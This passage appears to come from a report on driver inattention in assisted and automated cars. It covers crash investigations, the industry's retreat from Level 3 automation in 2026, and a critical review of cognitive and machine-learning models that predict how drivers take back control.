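US regulators have examined far more crashes involving Tesla's systems, most in less detail. When NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten seconds. These times are long compared with those in takeover experiments, so slow reactions alone cannot explain the crashes.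 The drivers either were not looking or were looking but expected the car to act.

Newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Level 2 system from Tesla. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA has escalated an inquiry into crashes in fog and other poor visibility, in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over. The inquiry covers 3.2 million cars and could lead to a recall. Another covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws. In the fog cases, the driver's failure is hard to separate from the car's, because the driver was supposed to be watching the road, but an alert would have given them a second chance to respond.

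The crash that gives Condon's article its title shows the risk of attributing a crash to a cause too early. In June 2026 a Tesla drove through a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 110 km/h and killed a woman inside her house. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A database that recorded only his first statement would have attributed the death to the automation.

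In October 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian on a motorway in Vallejo, California, at 2:35 in the morning. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, the driver reported using Full Self-Driving, and dashcam footage suggests that the car braked and steered away before the impact, but police had not yet extracted the data that would confirm which system was active. It would be premature to treat this crash as a case of inattention.

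### Why these crashes do not give a crash rate

To learn whether inattention makes assisted driving more dangerous than manual driving, researchers would need a full count of crashes, the distance driven with the system on, and a fair comparison with manual driving. All three are missing to varying degrees.

The count is incomplete because the United States has no federal rule requiring these systems to record data in a crash. Ford's data link does not report direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and how they learn of them, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive. If one company learns of 80% of its crashes and another learns of 20%, the first will appear four times as dangerous even if their cars are equally safe.

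Ford passed one billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Dividing the three BlueCruise deaths by that figure would not give a reliable death rate, because the NTSB chose to investigate the two crashes in which they occurred and did not set out to find every such crash. Much of the distance was also driven after 2024, in cars with later software.

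A fair comparison is harder still, because drivers can use BlueCruise hands-free only on mapped motorways with separate entrances and exits, which are already safer than most roads. Its users have bought or leased a recent car and subscribed to the feature, so they differ from the average motorist in age, income and probably caution. They also choose when to switch it on. The system will look safer than it is if they use it mainly on quiet roads in good weather, and more dangerous than it is if they use it mainly when they are tired or want to use a phone.

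Crash investigations show that a particular chain of events can happen outside a laboratory, such as a driver resetting an attention timer with brief glances. Developers of simulated drivers can check whether a model would reproduce that chain, but they should not tune the model to produce it as often as it appears in investigators' files.

### Level 4: removing the fallback driver

Google decided before any of these crashes not to rely on a human to take over. Around 2013 its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, let employees commute in cars with an automated motorway system. The employees had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were recording them. One, travelling at about 105 km/h, turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Others put on make-up, and at least one fell asleep. The company stopped developing the system and worked only on cars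 that would not need a person to step in. In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, described the footage as frightening and said the drivers had lost awareness of the context they needed to take over.

Waymo ran this trial itself and has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and its account does not give the number of drivers or how often their attention lapsed. However, the participants were employees who had promised to pay attention and knew they were on camera, so ordinary owners would probably not have been more attentive.

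Level 4 cars are designed to need no fallback driver, but developers still put operators in test cars whose software they do not yet trust. These operators have the same monitoring task as the operator in the Tempe crash. A second operator helps only if the two are not inattentive at the same time, so Uber's addition of real-time operator monitoring may have mattered as much as the second operator.

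Once the operator leaves the car, remote staff take over some of the work. SAE distinguishes *remote driving*, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance, from *remote assistance*, in which a person provides advice or information while the car drives itself. For example, a car might stop and send a request to a remote worker if its software cannot find a way past a badly parked lorry. The worker has to understand the scene without having followed the journey, much like a Level 3 driver who looks up from a film. But the car is usually stationary or moving slowly, so the worker may have a minute to respond instead of eight seconds.

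One worker can therefore cover several cars, as long as they do not all ask at once. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) then owned, said in 2023 that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time, with one worker for every 15 to 20 cars. Suppose that a worker covers 15 cars and that each needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two need help at the same moment is then

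1 − 0.97¹⁵ − (15 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁴) ≈ 7%

If ten workers shared 150 cars, more than ten cars would need help at once less than 1% of the time. Pooling works well while the requests are independent, but in December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at about the same time. Waymo said that the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. A sudden snowstorm would cause a similar surge of requests from a carmaker's thousands of Level 3 cars, but each request would go to the car's own driver, and the drivers least ready to respond could not pass it to a colleague.

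### Level 3 at the end of 2026

Manufacturers have built Level 3 cars, won approval for them and sold them for use in limited conditions, but public data do not show how customers take back control. No manufacturer appears to have published takeover times, rates of unanswered requests or crash rates for Level 3 customers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* compares datasets and lists only one for Level 3, L3Pilot. That project ran European trials on public roads and released processed indicators but no recordings of individual takeovers. Researchers have tested a simulated driver using touchscreen recordings from Mercedes cars, but those recordings do not show how Level 3 customers take back control either.

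This question may stay open for some time, because the companies that could have supplied the data are withdrawing from Level 3. BMW plans to stop offering its Level 3 system in the 7 Series and to strengthen its Level 2 assistance, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, has shelved a Level 3 system it had announced as ready in February 2025. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* (November 2026), a German trade magazine article, described Mercedes and BMW as leaving Level 3 for the time being.

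| Company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| BMW | Withdrawing its Level 3 system from the 7 Series |
| Mercedes | Pausing Level 3; hands-free Level 2 in the US from spring 2027 |
| Stellantis | Level 3 system shelved before any customer received it |
| Volkswagen | Level 3 planned for customers in China in the second half of 2027 |
| GM | Eyes-off motorway driving planned for 2028, which GM does not call Level 3 |

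#### Cost, demand and safety as reasons

The reasons reported for the retreat are mostly commercial. Stellantis stopped because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. Mobility Global, a data firm cited by 快科技, attributes the retreat to a narrow range of operating conditions, high cost and infrequent use. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* reports that Mercedes found the technology too limited for real conditions. Few owners will pay much for a system that works only on certain roads at certain speeds, because it gives them few chances to watch a film.

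None of these reports mentions customers who failed to take over, but safety still affects the cost. At Level 3 some of the responsibility for a crash moves from the driver to the manufacturer, which has to pay for backup hardware, testing of rare situations and legal risk. A manufacturer that cannot predict whether its customers will respond in time must allow for the least responsive ones. Unpredictable drivers could therefore have made Level 3 unprofitable even if they caused no crashes, but no published figures show how much of the cost they account for.

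GM comes closest to objecting to the handover itself. At an event in October 2026, its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports his argument that there is a gap between systems that need a human ready to take over and systems that do not, and that the SAE levels obscure this gap because they look like a continuous scale. GM plans to introduce its system on motorways with the 2028 Escalade IQ, an electric SUV, and later extend it to its pickups and other SUVs.

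Whatever GM calls its system, it is Level 4 only if it can always bring the car to a safe stop when nobody responds. Earlier reports said that a human would still have to drive on exit ramps and complicated city streets. GM's test vehicles have covered more than five million miles in eight months, but tests of pre-production cars cannot show how customers will behave after a year of ownership.

Volkswagen, by contrast, is preparing to launch Level 3. Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* describes a plan to put it in customers' cars in China, using software that Volkswagen is developing with the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics. If the cars arrive on schedule and Volkswagen or the Chinese authorities publish the data, they could provide the first large dataset on takeovers by customers.

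The companies leaving Level 3 are selling more capable Level 2 systems. According to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, Mercedes' new system will steer, overtake and take exits by itself on approved American motorways at up to 137 km/h. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, describes an industry focusing on Level 2 systems that imitate Level 3 performance. The driver of such a car has as little to do as a Level 3 driver but still has to supervise.

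## Simulating a driver's attention from psychological theory

Hardly any data exist on how Level 3 customers take back control, so carmakers have reason to simulate it. For a driver watching a film on the motorway, a simulation has to predict when they would next look up unprompted and how long they would take to brake or steer after an alert. Models built from psychological theory simulate what the driver sees, remembers and decides, a fraction of a second at a time. Some researchers write the rules for those decisions by hand, while others let the model learn them by trial and error, within limits that theory sets on the simulated driver's vision and memory.

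### Hand-written rules in ACT-R

In ACT-R, each module of the simulated mind, such as vision or memory, puts its latest result in a small store called a buffer. The central system compares the buffers with a list of if–then rules and carries out one rule that matches. Each rule takes 50 milliseconds by default, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Moving the eyes, recalling a fact or lifting a hand adds time.

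In 2006 Dario Salvucci used ACT-R to build a simulated driver that steers manually. It steers using a near point on the road, which shows whether the car is in the middle of its lane, and a far point, which shows where the road is going. *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* (2016) used the same mechanism for its baseline driver. ACT-R's central system carries out one rule at a time, so rules for using a phone have to alternate with rules for steering. If using the phone takes four rules in a row, the driver goes at least 0.2 seconds without correcting the wheel and the car drifts, so Salvucci did not need a separate rule to make the driver weave while using a phone.

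The theory still has to specify where two tasks interfere with each other. *Multitasking While Driving* adapted Salvucci's simulated driver to compare competition for the central system with competition for a working-memory store. The choice matters for a driver doing mental arithmetic while watching the road, because a model that included only competition for the eyes would predict no interference.

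*Towards a Cognitive Model of the Takeover in Highly Automated Driving* (Scharfe and Russwinkel, 2019) presents ACT-R rules for a driver taking over from automation, which Salvucci's model did not include. The simulated driver works on a side task and keeps checking for a takeover request. When a request appears, the driver looks at the signal, drops the side task, recalls what the signal means and moves its hands to the wheel. It then checks the lane ahead, the left lane and the right lane, and stores whether each contains a car. If the right lane is free, it moves over, as German traffic law requires. Otherwise, it follows the car in front, or overtakes if the gap is closing.

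Scharfe and Russwinkel tested these rules using recordings from real traffic around Stuttgart. The car seemed to drive itself, but a co-driver was steering it with hidden controls. They wrote the rules partly from videos of 14 people and compared the result with recordings of 14 others.

| Step after the request | Simulated driver | Median of 14 people |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the signal | 0.37 s | 0.96 s |
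| Stops the side task | 0.62 s | 1.08 s |
| Hands reach the wheel | 0.62 s | 1.32 s |
| Looks at the road | 1.02 s | 2.28 s |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.95, which Scharfe and Russwinkel take as evidence that the model validly represents the takeover. But there are only four points, and the times rise in both columns because the steps come in order. A model that put the steps at one, two, three and four seconds would have a correlation of 0.91 with the same people's times. The errors in seconds are more informative. The simulated driver looks at the road 1.26 seconds too early, and a car at 100 km/h travels 35 metres in that time.

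Scharfe and Russwinkel suggest that people in real traffic attended to other things before they looked at the signal. That would delay every step equally, but the error roughly doubles between the first step and the last, so there must be another cause as well. Some of the missing time goes to physical movements that ACT-R doesn't simulate. It models the hands but not the feet, and it can't model a driver turning round in the seat. The model did worst for people who had been reading a newspaper or searching for something behind them, which fits the finding from takeover experiments that a handheld device delays drivers more than a screen they only look at.

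### Deciding where to look

A driver who has just looked up from a film can check only one place at a time. The SEEV theory uses four factors to predict how people divide their gaze between areas. *Salience* is how much something stands out, *effort* is how far the eyes have to move to reach it, *expectancy* is how often the information there changes, and *value* is how much it matters to the task. A driver who looked according to expectancy and value alone would come close to Moray and Inagaki's optimal sampler. Salience and effort explain why real drivers depart from it, for instance by neglecting a mirror that is awkward to see.

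Scharfe-Scherf, Wiese and Russwinkel (2022), in *A Cognitive Model to Anticipate Variations of Situation Awareness and Attention*, replaced ACT-R's standard vision module with one based on this theory. The eyes go to whatever has the highest score:

guidance value = relevance + salience − effort

Relevance combines expectancy and value. An object's relevance drops when the simulated driver looks at it, then recovers at a set rate, so the eyes keep returning to places where things change. In an example with invented numbers, a film has a relevance of 6 and needs no effort, because the eyes are already on it. An unlit warning lamp with a relevance of 1 and an effort of 2 scores −1, so the driver ignores it. When the lamp starts to flash, its salience rises to 10 and its score to 9, and the driver looks from the film to the lamp. The modeller has to choose all these numbers, including how interesting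 the film is.

The rest of the model resembles the 2019 version, except that at several points more than one rule applies and the program picks among them at random. Before changing lane, for example, it may check the mirror, look over its shoulder, or do both. Scharfe-Scherf and colleagues added this random choice to reproduce the variety among real drivers. They left ACT-R's timings at their default values and fitted nothing to the data.

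They then ran the model 60 times in each of six motorway scenarios at 120 km/h and compared it with 20 people who had gone through each scenario three times in a simulator. The table gives the average time to the first decision about what to do, right or wrong, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Best manoeuvre | Traffic | People | Simulated driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | Simple | 5.06 s (2.07) | 4.92 s (0.50) |
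| Move right | Complex | 5.34 s (2.23) | 9.20 s (1.40) |
| Follow | Simple | 5.09 s (1.79) | 5.94 s (0.42) |
| Follow | Complex | 5.11 s (3.13) | 5.95 s (0.43) |
| Move left | Simple | 4.84 s (1.73) | 4.63 s (0.76) |
| Move left | Complex | 5.69 s (3.11) | 4.63 s (0.72) |

Four of the model's six averages are within a second of the human ones, which is respectable for a model with no fitted parameters, but the human averages hardly differ from one another. A constant guess of 5.2 seconds would be off by 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 for the model, although the 5.2 comes from the human data. The model was supposed to explain how traffic changes the decision, but it predicts a large delay where people showed almost none and fails to predict any delay where theirs was longest.

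The spread of times is a bigger problem for anyone setting a time budget. In the complex following scenario, the slowest person took 23.5 seconds and the slowest simulated driver 7.1. The model's random choice between a mirror and a shoulder check produces some variation, but not the extreme slowness of a few people. The model also made 42 wrong decisions in 360 takeovers, compared with 13 by the participants. Its errors mostly came from overlooking vehicles or changing speed too much at the start, whereas people mostly felt overwhelmed and braked hard. An assistance system that relied on the model would therefore be designed for different mistakes from those people make.

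### Planned exits

Drivers with plenty of warning often choose to wait, so a model of how fast they can act will predict earlier takeovers than actually occur. Tan and Zhang, in *A Computational Cognitive Model of Driver Response Time* (2022), modelled that choice for motorway exits. They used a different architecture, QN-MHP, which treats the brain as a network of queues. Signals pass through stations for hearing, vision, decisions and movement, and each station adds time. The model consists of equations, so a car could calculate the response time without running a full simulation.

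In this model an alert can take a fast route, which leads to an almost automatic look at the road, or a slow one on which the driver deliberately delays looking up. The chance of the slow route is the average of the driver's trust in the automation and their absorption in the side task, both as percentages. After the first look at the road, the driver may go back to the side task, keep watching, or take over. Each driver has a threshold, the least time before the exit at which they are still willing to wait. While they are watching the road, the chance that they decide to take over is

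(*t* ÷ (*w* − *a* − *θ*))²

where *t* is the time since that first look, *w* is the warning time, *a* is how long the first look took to come, and *θ* is the threshold. Suppose that the car gives 60 seconds' warning, the driver looks up after two, and the threshold is 18. The bottom of the fraction is then 40 seconds. Ten seconds after looking up, the chance is 6%, after 20 seconds it is 25%, and after 40 seconds the driver is certain to take over.

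Tan and Zhang tested the equations on ten people who played a phone game in a simulator and had between 16 and 60 seconds' warning of each exit. When they fitted the model to three takeovers from each person and predicted the fourth, it accounted for 97% of the variation in takeover time, with a typical error of 3.02 seconds. When they fitted it to seven people and predicted the other three, it accounted for 76%, with a typical error of 8.10 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 225 metres. Tan and Zhang suggest that people differ in how they handle a planned exit, so a person's own earlier takeovers are a better guide than other people's. That is plausible, but three test drivers are too few to show how large the difference is.

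For one of those three drivers, the model explained 84% of the variation but was off by 11.5 seconds. For another, it explained 40% and was off by 6.6 seconds. The share of variation explained (R²) can therefore be high even for a driver whose takeovers the model badly mistimes.

A more basic difficulty is that some of the inputs do not exist yet when the car needs the prediction. Tan and Zhang measured how long each person switched between the road and the game after the alert, and how many times their eyes settled on the road before they took over. The researchers fed both measurements into the equations. To use the model before a handover, a car would have to predict these glances too.

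Researchers have also used ACT-R to predict the mental workload of a takeover, but a workload score would have to be converted into seconds before a car could compare it with a time budget. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 143 papers in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* and found that prediction methods generally still account poorly for differences between people in experience, cognitive ability and physiological response.

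### Why a glance away from the road ends

Drivers who look at a screen nearly always look back before anything goes wrong. In the 1960s John Senders and colleagues studied this habit by having people drive in a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. Drivers slowed down when the experimenters made the blind periods longer. When the speed was fixed and drivers controlled the visor, they opened it sooner at higher speeds. Senders and colleagues proposed that drivers who cannot see the road grow more uncertain about what the traffic ahead is doing and where the car is in its lane, and that they act to keep this uncertainty within bounds.

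Later models also accounted for drivers' priorities. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes one in which a simulated driver is more likely to look at whatever is both important and uncertain. In the experiment behind it, experimenters told people following another car to prioritize either a steady speed or a steady gap, and sometimes made the accelerator unreliable. Both the instructions and the unreliable accelerator changed where people looked.

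Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, combine the two considerations into a single score. Their model generates many possible sequences of actions for the next four seconds and scores each by how well it would achieve the driver's goals, such as keeping up speed, and by how much the driver would learn about the road. The simulated driver takes the first step of the best-scoring sequence, and the process repeats. Checking the mirror before overtaking scores well because it shows whether the next lane is free, even though it brings the car no closer to its destination. Engström and colleagues show that the same scoring makes the driver cautious when passing something that blocks the view and makes it look up from a phone at intervals, which they offer as a demonstration that one principle can produce both habits.

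### A supervisor that learns when to look up

In *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) object to hand-written rules because whoever writes them has to foresee how drivers will adapt, for example how their glances will change when a new car steers itself. They instead assume that people come to divide their attention about as well as their limitations allow. On this assumption, drivers who use a screen settle on a pattern that suits the road, the task and their own eyes and memory, even if using the screen at all is unwise.

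The simulated driver has three parts, each of which learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. One part steers and controls speed, another searches for items on a screen inside the car, and a supervisor decides from moment to moment which of the other two can use the eyes.

The driving part receives no reward for staying on the road near the speed limit, but it loses one point for every tenth of a second off the road, and more points if its speed is over 10 km/h from the limit. The search part loses a point for each second it spends taking in items and receives a bonus when it finishes. The supervisor's reward is the sum of the two, with the driving reward multiplied by five, so the supervisor loses 50 points for a full second off the road.

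These penalties arrive too late to serve as warnings, because the car has already left the road. The supervisor relies on *value*, each part's learned estimate of the total reward still to come. During training, the program blanks out the driving part's view at random for 0.2 to 5 seconds, so this part learns that high uncertainty tends to lead to penalties. When the eyes go to the screen, the value of driving falls while the value of the search rises with each item checked. The supervisor has learned at what point looking back at the road brings more reward. Moving the eyes takes 0.2 seconds in each direction, and the car drives on unwatched during that time.

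While the eyes are away, the simulated driver keeps a running guess of where the car is. It works this out from the last known position and a slightly unreliable sense of time. Its uncertainty about that position, *σ*, changes at every step of 0.1 seconds:

eyes on the screen: new *σ* = √(*σ*² + *σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₜ²)

eyes on the road: new *σ* = √(*w*ₚ²*σ*² + *w*ₒ²*σ*ₒ²)

Here *σ*ₚ is the noise in the car's movement, *σ*ₜ the noise in the driver's sense of time, and *σ*ₒ the noise in what the driver sees. The weights *w*ₚ and *w*ₒ add up to one, and the larger weight goes to whichever is less noisy, the driver's prediction or the view of the road. The first line can only increase *σ*. The second normally reduces it over several steps, so a driver who has just looked up is still partly unsure of the car's position.

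#### A glance in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the uncertainty grows. Suppose that each 0.1-second step with the eyes away adds an error of 0.1 metres, and that the driver starts with no uncertainty and looks up when it reaches 0.4 metres. Because the squares of the errors add, the uncertainty after *n* steps is 0.1 × √*n* metres, so the driver looks up after 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds. If lane centring, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane, halves the error per step, the driver looks up after 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds.

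| Time with eyes away | Uncertainty without lane centring | Uncertainty with lane centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.2 m | 0.1 m |
| 1.6 s | **0.4 m** | 0.2 m |
| 3.6 s | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| 6.4 s | 0.8 m | **0.4 m** |

Halving the error quadruples the length of the glance to 6.4 seconds, so at 100 km/h the car travels 178 metres instead of 44 before its driver looks up. If a narrow lane halved the tolerable error to 0.2 metres, the same calculation would give an unassisted glance of 0.4 seconds.

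These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The real model has no fixed distance limit. It uses both values to learn when to stop, so a driver who has nearly finished with the screen may keep looking at it a little longer.

The model also cannot represent the danger of a driver missing a stationary car ahead. Senders named two sources of uncertainty, but the simulated road has no traffic, so the model includes only uncertainty about the car's position. A driver with good lane centring could be quite certain of being in the middle of the lane and still not know about the stationary car, as may have happened in the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio. To predict glances in that situation, the model would also need to include uncertainty about the road ahead, which lane centring does not reduce.

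### Testing the supervisor

Jokinen and colleagues first compared the model with people who searched a screen while driving in a simulator. The eight conditions combined two speeds (60 and 120 km/h), two screen sizes (six or nine items) and searches with or without a target. The model reproduced most of the differences between conditions.

| Measure, averaged within each condition | R² |
|---|---|
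| Time to finish the search | 0.93 |
| Length of a glance at the screen | 0.89 |
| Number of glances per search | 0.77 |
| Sideways position error | 0.53 |

Jokinen and colleagues adjusted the model's noise settings on these data, so the table shows how well the model can be made to fit them, not how well it predicts. The weakest result is for the car's position, which matters most for safety. They suggest the cause may be a difference between the model's road and the experiment's, which varied slightly in width.

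For the second test, they kept those settings and used recordings from more than 100 Mercedes test vehicles, which employees also drove for commuting and leisure. The recordings run from February 2022 to February 2023 and contain 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use from 7,511 trips. A typical sequence lasted about 11 seconds and involved five touches. The model predicted that glances get shorter as speed rises and longer when lane centring is on, and the recordings showed both effects. The fit had an R² of 0.97 and a root-mean-square error of 1.7.

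This is impressive for a model tuned only on people in a simulator. Before building a new assistance feature, a designer could use the model to get a sensible answer about whether it would lengthen glances. But the R² comes from six averages rather than 27,676 separate predictions. Jokinen and colleagues divided the sequences into three speed ranges, with lane centring on or off, and compared the model with the average glance in each group. Any model that gets the direction and rough proportion of both effects right will score highly.

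A model can predict a group's average glance correctly and still be wrong about each driver. If one driver glances at the screen for one second at a time and another for five, a model that predicts three seconds matches their average but is two seconds off for both. The recordings contained no personal information, so they could not show whether the model suits a particular driver. The error of 1.7 is also hard to interpret. Jokinen and colleagues describe the errors as slight, but if the figure is in seconds, like the glances, it is longer than the whole unassisted glance in the example above.

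The test also didn't cover Level 3. When lane centring was on, adaptive cruise control was managing the speed, which made the system Level 2. Those drivers still had to supervise, so they had a reason to end each glance away from the road. A Level 3 user may watch a film for half an hour, and if the car drives well and gives notice when it needs help, the value of driving need not fall throughout that time. The model might then correctly predict that the user doesn't look up, but this would not show how quickly they would respond to a request to take over.

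### Gathering evidence before braking

Once the driver is looking at the road, a different kind of model, the *evidence accumulation model*, can predict when they will brake. It assumes that people add up noisy evidence over time and act when the total reaches a threshold. McDonald's review of takeover research singled out these models as promising. For braking, the main evidence is *looming*, the growth in the apparent size of the vehicle ahead. A common measure of looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of the time to collision.

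Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used such a model for the silent failures of cruise control in their simulator. Leaving out random noise and one term that they set to zero, the driver's evidence *A* grows as

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × (actual looming − expected looming)

and the driver brakes when *A* reaches 1. The gain *k* sets how strongly the driver responds to what they see. By fitting the average reaction times in five earlier studies of manual driving, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues arrived at *k* = 2.7.

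The equation implies that looming, added up over time, equals the logarithm of the ratio of the starting gap to the current gap. A manual driver who expects no looming therefore brakes when the gap has shrunk to e^(−1/2.7), or 69%, of its starting length. In the experiment, cars followed at 100 km/h with a gap of 2.5 seconds, or 69 metres. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to 48 metres, or 69% of its starting length, after 3.5 seconds.

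A driver using adaptive cruise control expects the car to brake, so some looming doesn't surprise them. According to the equation, this driver brakes when the gap falls to 69% of what it would have been if the system were working. If they expect a gap of 60 metres by then, they brake at 41 metres, half a second later than the manual driver. The rival explanation is low arousal, which the model represents by keeping the expectation at zero and lowering the gain. With the gain of 1.1 that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tried, the driver brakes after 4.9 seconds, when the gap is 28 metres.

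Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had to refit the models because the reaction times calculated in advance were longer than the real ones. After that, only the model based on expectation could predict the average delay with the same settings that fitted driving without the adaptive system. That is a considerable advantage for a car that has to predict a driver's response to a failure nobody has yet seen. The model also represents the mistaken belief of Victor's test-track drivers separately from where the driver is looking.

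*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to traffic. Several found that evidence accumulation predicts response timing better than a fixed reaction time or a fixed looming threshold. In one from 2021, the model fit real crashes and near-crashes better when looming still counted during glances away from the road, but at a reduced weight. A driver looking at a phone may therefore still notice an object growing larger in peripheral vision, but more slowly. In another, brain recordings supported the finding that cognitive load made pedestrians respond more weakly to evidence about an approaching car, which resembles a lower gain.

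However, in a 2018 comparison that Bontje and colleagues include, a statistical regression predicted braking times better than the accumulator did. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, a looming-based model of braking helped predict when drivers would switch off their assistance, but other car-following models helped about as much, so data from ordinary roads may not show which theory is right. Most of the publications with fitted models used one set of parameters for all participants, and most did not test the model on new data. Bontje and colleagues also left out studies of takeovers from automation, so the evidence for accumulation in manual driving applies to takeovers only if drivers respond similarly after a takeover request.

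A model of this kind can still describe variation in drivers' responses. Mole and colleagues' model of responses to silent steering failures represents how response times vary between drivers and from one occasion to the next for the same driver. It predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. A model that predicts only the typical response could easily miss these outcomes, because the typical driver may respond in time.

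### Drowsiness, mind-wandering and trust built over months

None of these models represents how a driver changes over a long journey. ACT-R's rules take 50 milliseconds in the first minute and in the third hour. Lowering the gain in an accumulation model slows the driver's response, as drowsiness does, but the modeller has to choose the lower value. To predict drowsiness, the model would need an equation for how the gain falls with hours awake, time of day and the monotony of the road. It would also have to allow for a driver who stops responding altogether, since a sleeping driver may never brake. In the equation above, even a very low gain only delays braking while the gap keeps closing.

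Mind-wandering is harder to represent because nothing visible changes. In Jokinen's model, uncertainty shrinks whenever the eyes are on the road, so a driver who stares ahead while planning dinner would count as fully informed. Yet a fixed stare at the road was one of the warning signs in the Volvo experiments. A modeller could increase the blur in what such a driver sees, so that looking helps them less. But a camera could not easily measure how much blur to add, so a personal model would have to infer it from late or missing responses.

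Some of the models include trust, but not as something that develops over months of ownership. Tan and Zhang take it from a questionnaire after each takeover. In Jokinen's model, trust is the extra uncertainty that the simulated driver has learned to tolerate when lane centring is on. The driver learns this by practising in the simulation, and so learns roughly what the system can do. Over-trust would arise if researchers trained the driver with a good lane-centring system and then tested it with a worse one, much as an owner might keep motorway habits when driving through roadworks.

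*Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* comes closer to modelling how reliance changes. It uses ACT-R to simulate people adapting to automation through experience. But it covers only a simple laboratory task, and the paper lists workload, people's mental models of the system and how understandable the system is as factors still to add. The model would also have to cover far longer periods, because an owner's trust may depend on hundreds of trips, a software update and a story from a neighbour. Two owners of the same car will have different histories, so some researchers fit the simulated driver to one person's data, as *Modeling human driver in takeover scenarios* does with a model based on ACT-R.

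## Forecasting the driver from recorded data

Researchers can also forecast takeovers without a theory of why drivers look away or respond late. They record many drivers' eyes, bodies and surroundings, note how each takeover went, and train a program to find the patterns that preceded the bad ones. The program is usually a *classifier*, which assigns each new case to one of a few categories, such as good or bad takeovers. In 2026 one team instead trained a program to predict the driver's posture from moment to moment, which is closer to what a simulated driver does.

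### From body signals to a forecast

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, built a typical classifier using data from two Level 3 simulator experiments. Drivers did a visual memory task on a tablet until a takeover request interrupted them. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 828 takeovers by 129 students.

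They reduced the last few seconds before each request to 37 numbers. Most were measures of the driver, such as average heart rate, the largest rise in skin conductance, the share of time spent looking at the road, and how often the eyes switched between road and tablet. Three described the situation: whether there was oncoming traffic, whether the driver had to change lane, and whether the time budget was short (3 to 4 seconds) or long (6 to 7 seconds).

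The researchers then labelled a takeover as bad if the driver crashed, if the time to collision was unusually short, or if the reaction time, acceleration or wandering within the lane was more than two standard deviations above the average. This gave 109 bad takeovers and 719 good ones. A bad takeover was therefore much worse than other students' takeovers, but not necessarily dangerous.

Du and colleagues' best classifier was a *random forest* of 300 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether skin conductance rose above a certain value, and the forest outputs the result that most trees reach. Because bad takeovers were scarce, they deleted 300 good ones from the training data and generated artificial bad ones by blending real ones. They tested the forest on about 13 people at a time, using only people whose data had not been used to train it, so the scores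 apply to new drivers, at least among students in their early twenties.

With three seconds of data, the forest reached an accuracy of 84.3% and an F1 score of 64.0%. It did better than the five other methods tested across all the window lengths.

### Accuracy and F1 when bad takeovers are rare

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that are correct. Since 719 of the 828 takeovers were good, a program that always predicted "good" would be 86.8% accurate. That is higher than the forest's accuracy, even though the program would miss every bad takeover.

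The F1 score combines two other measures. *Precision* is the share of warnings that are right, and *recall* is the share of bad takeovers that get a warning:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Good takeovers that the program correctly lets pass do not appear in this formula, so a large number of them cannot inflate the score.

Du and colleagues report a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 63.9%. These figures fit an accuracy of 84.3% only if each is an average of two values, one calculated with good takeovers as the positive class and the other with bad takeovers. Working backwards on that assumption gives approximate counts.

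| | Random forest | Always "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad takeovers caught | 39 | 0 |
| Bad takeovers missed | 70 | 109 |
| False alarms | 60 | 0 |
| Good takeovers let pass | 659 | 719 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 87% |
| F1, averaged over both categories | 64% | 46% |
| F1 for bad takeovers alone | 38% | 0% |

On these counts, the forest missed nearly two-thirds of the bad takeovers, and most of its warnings were false. Its warnings were still better than chance, because 39% of the takeovers it flagged went badly, compared with 13% of all takeovers.

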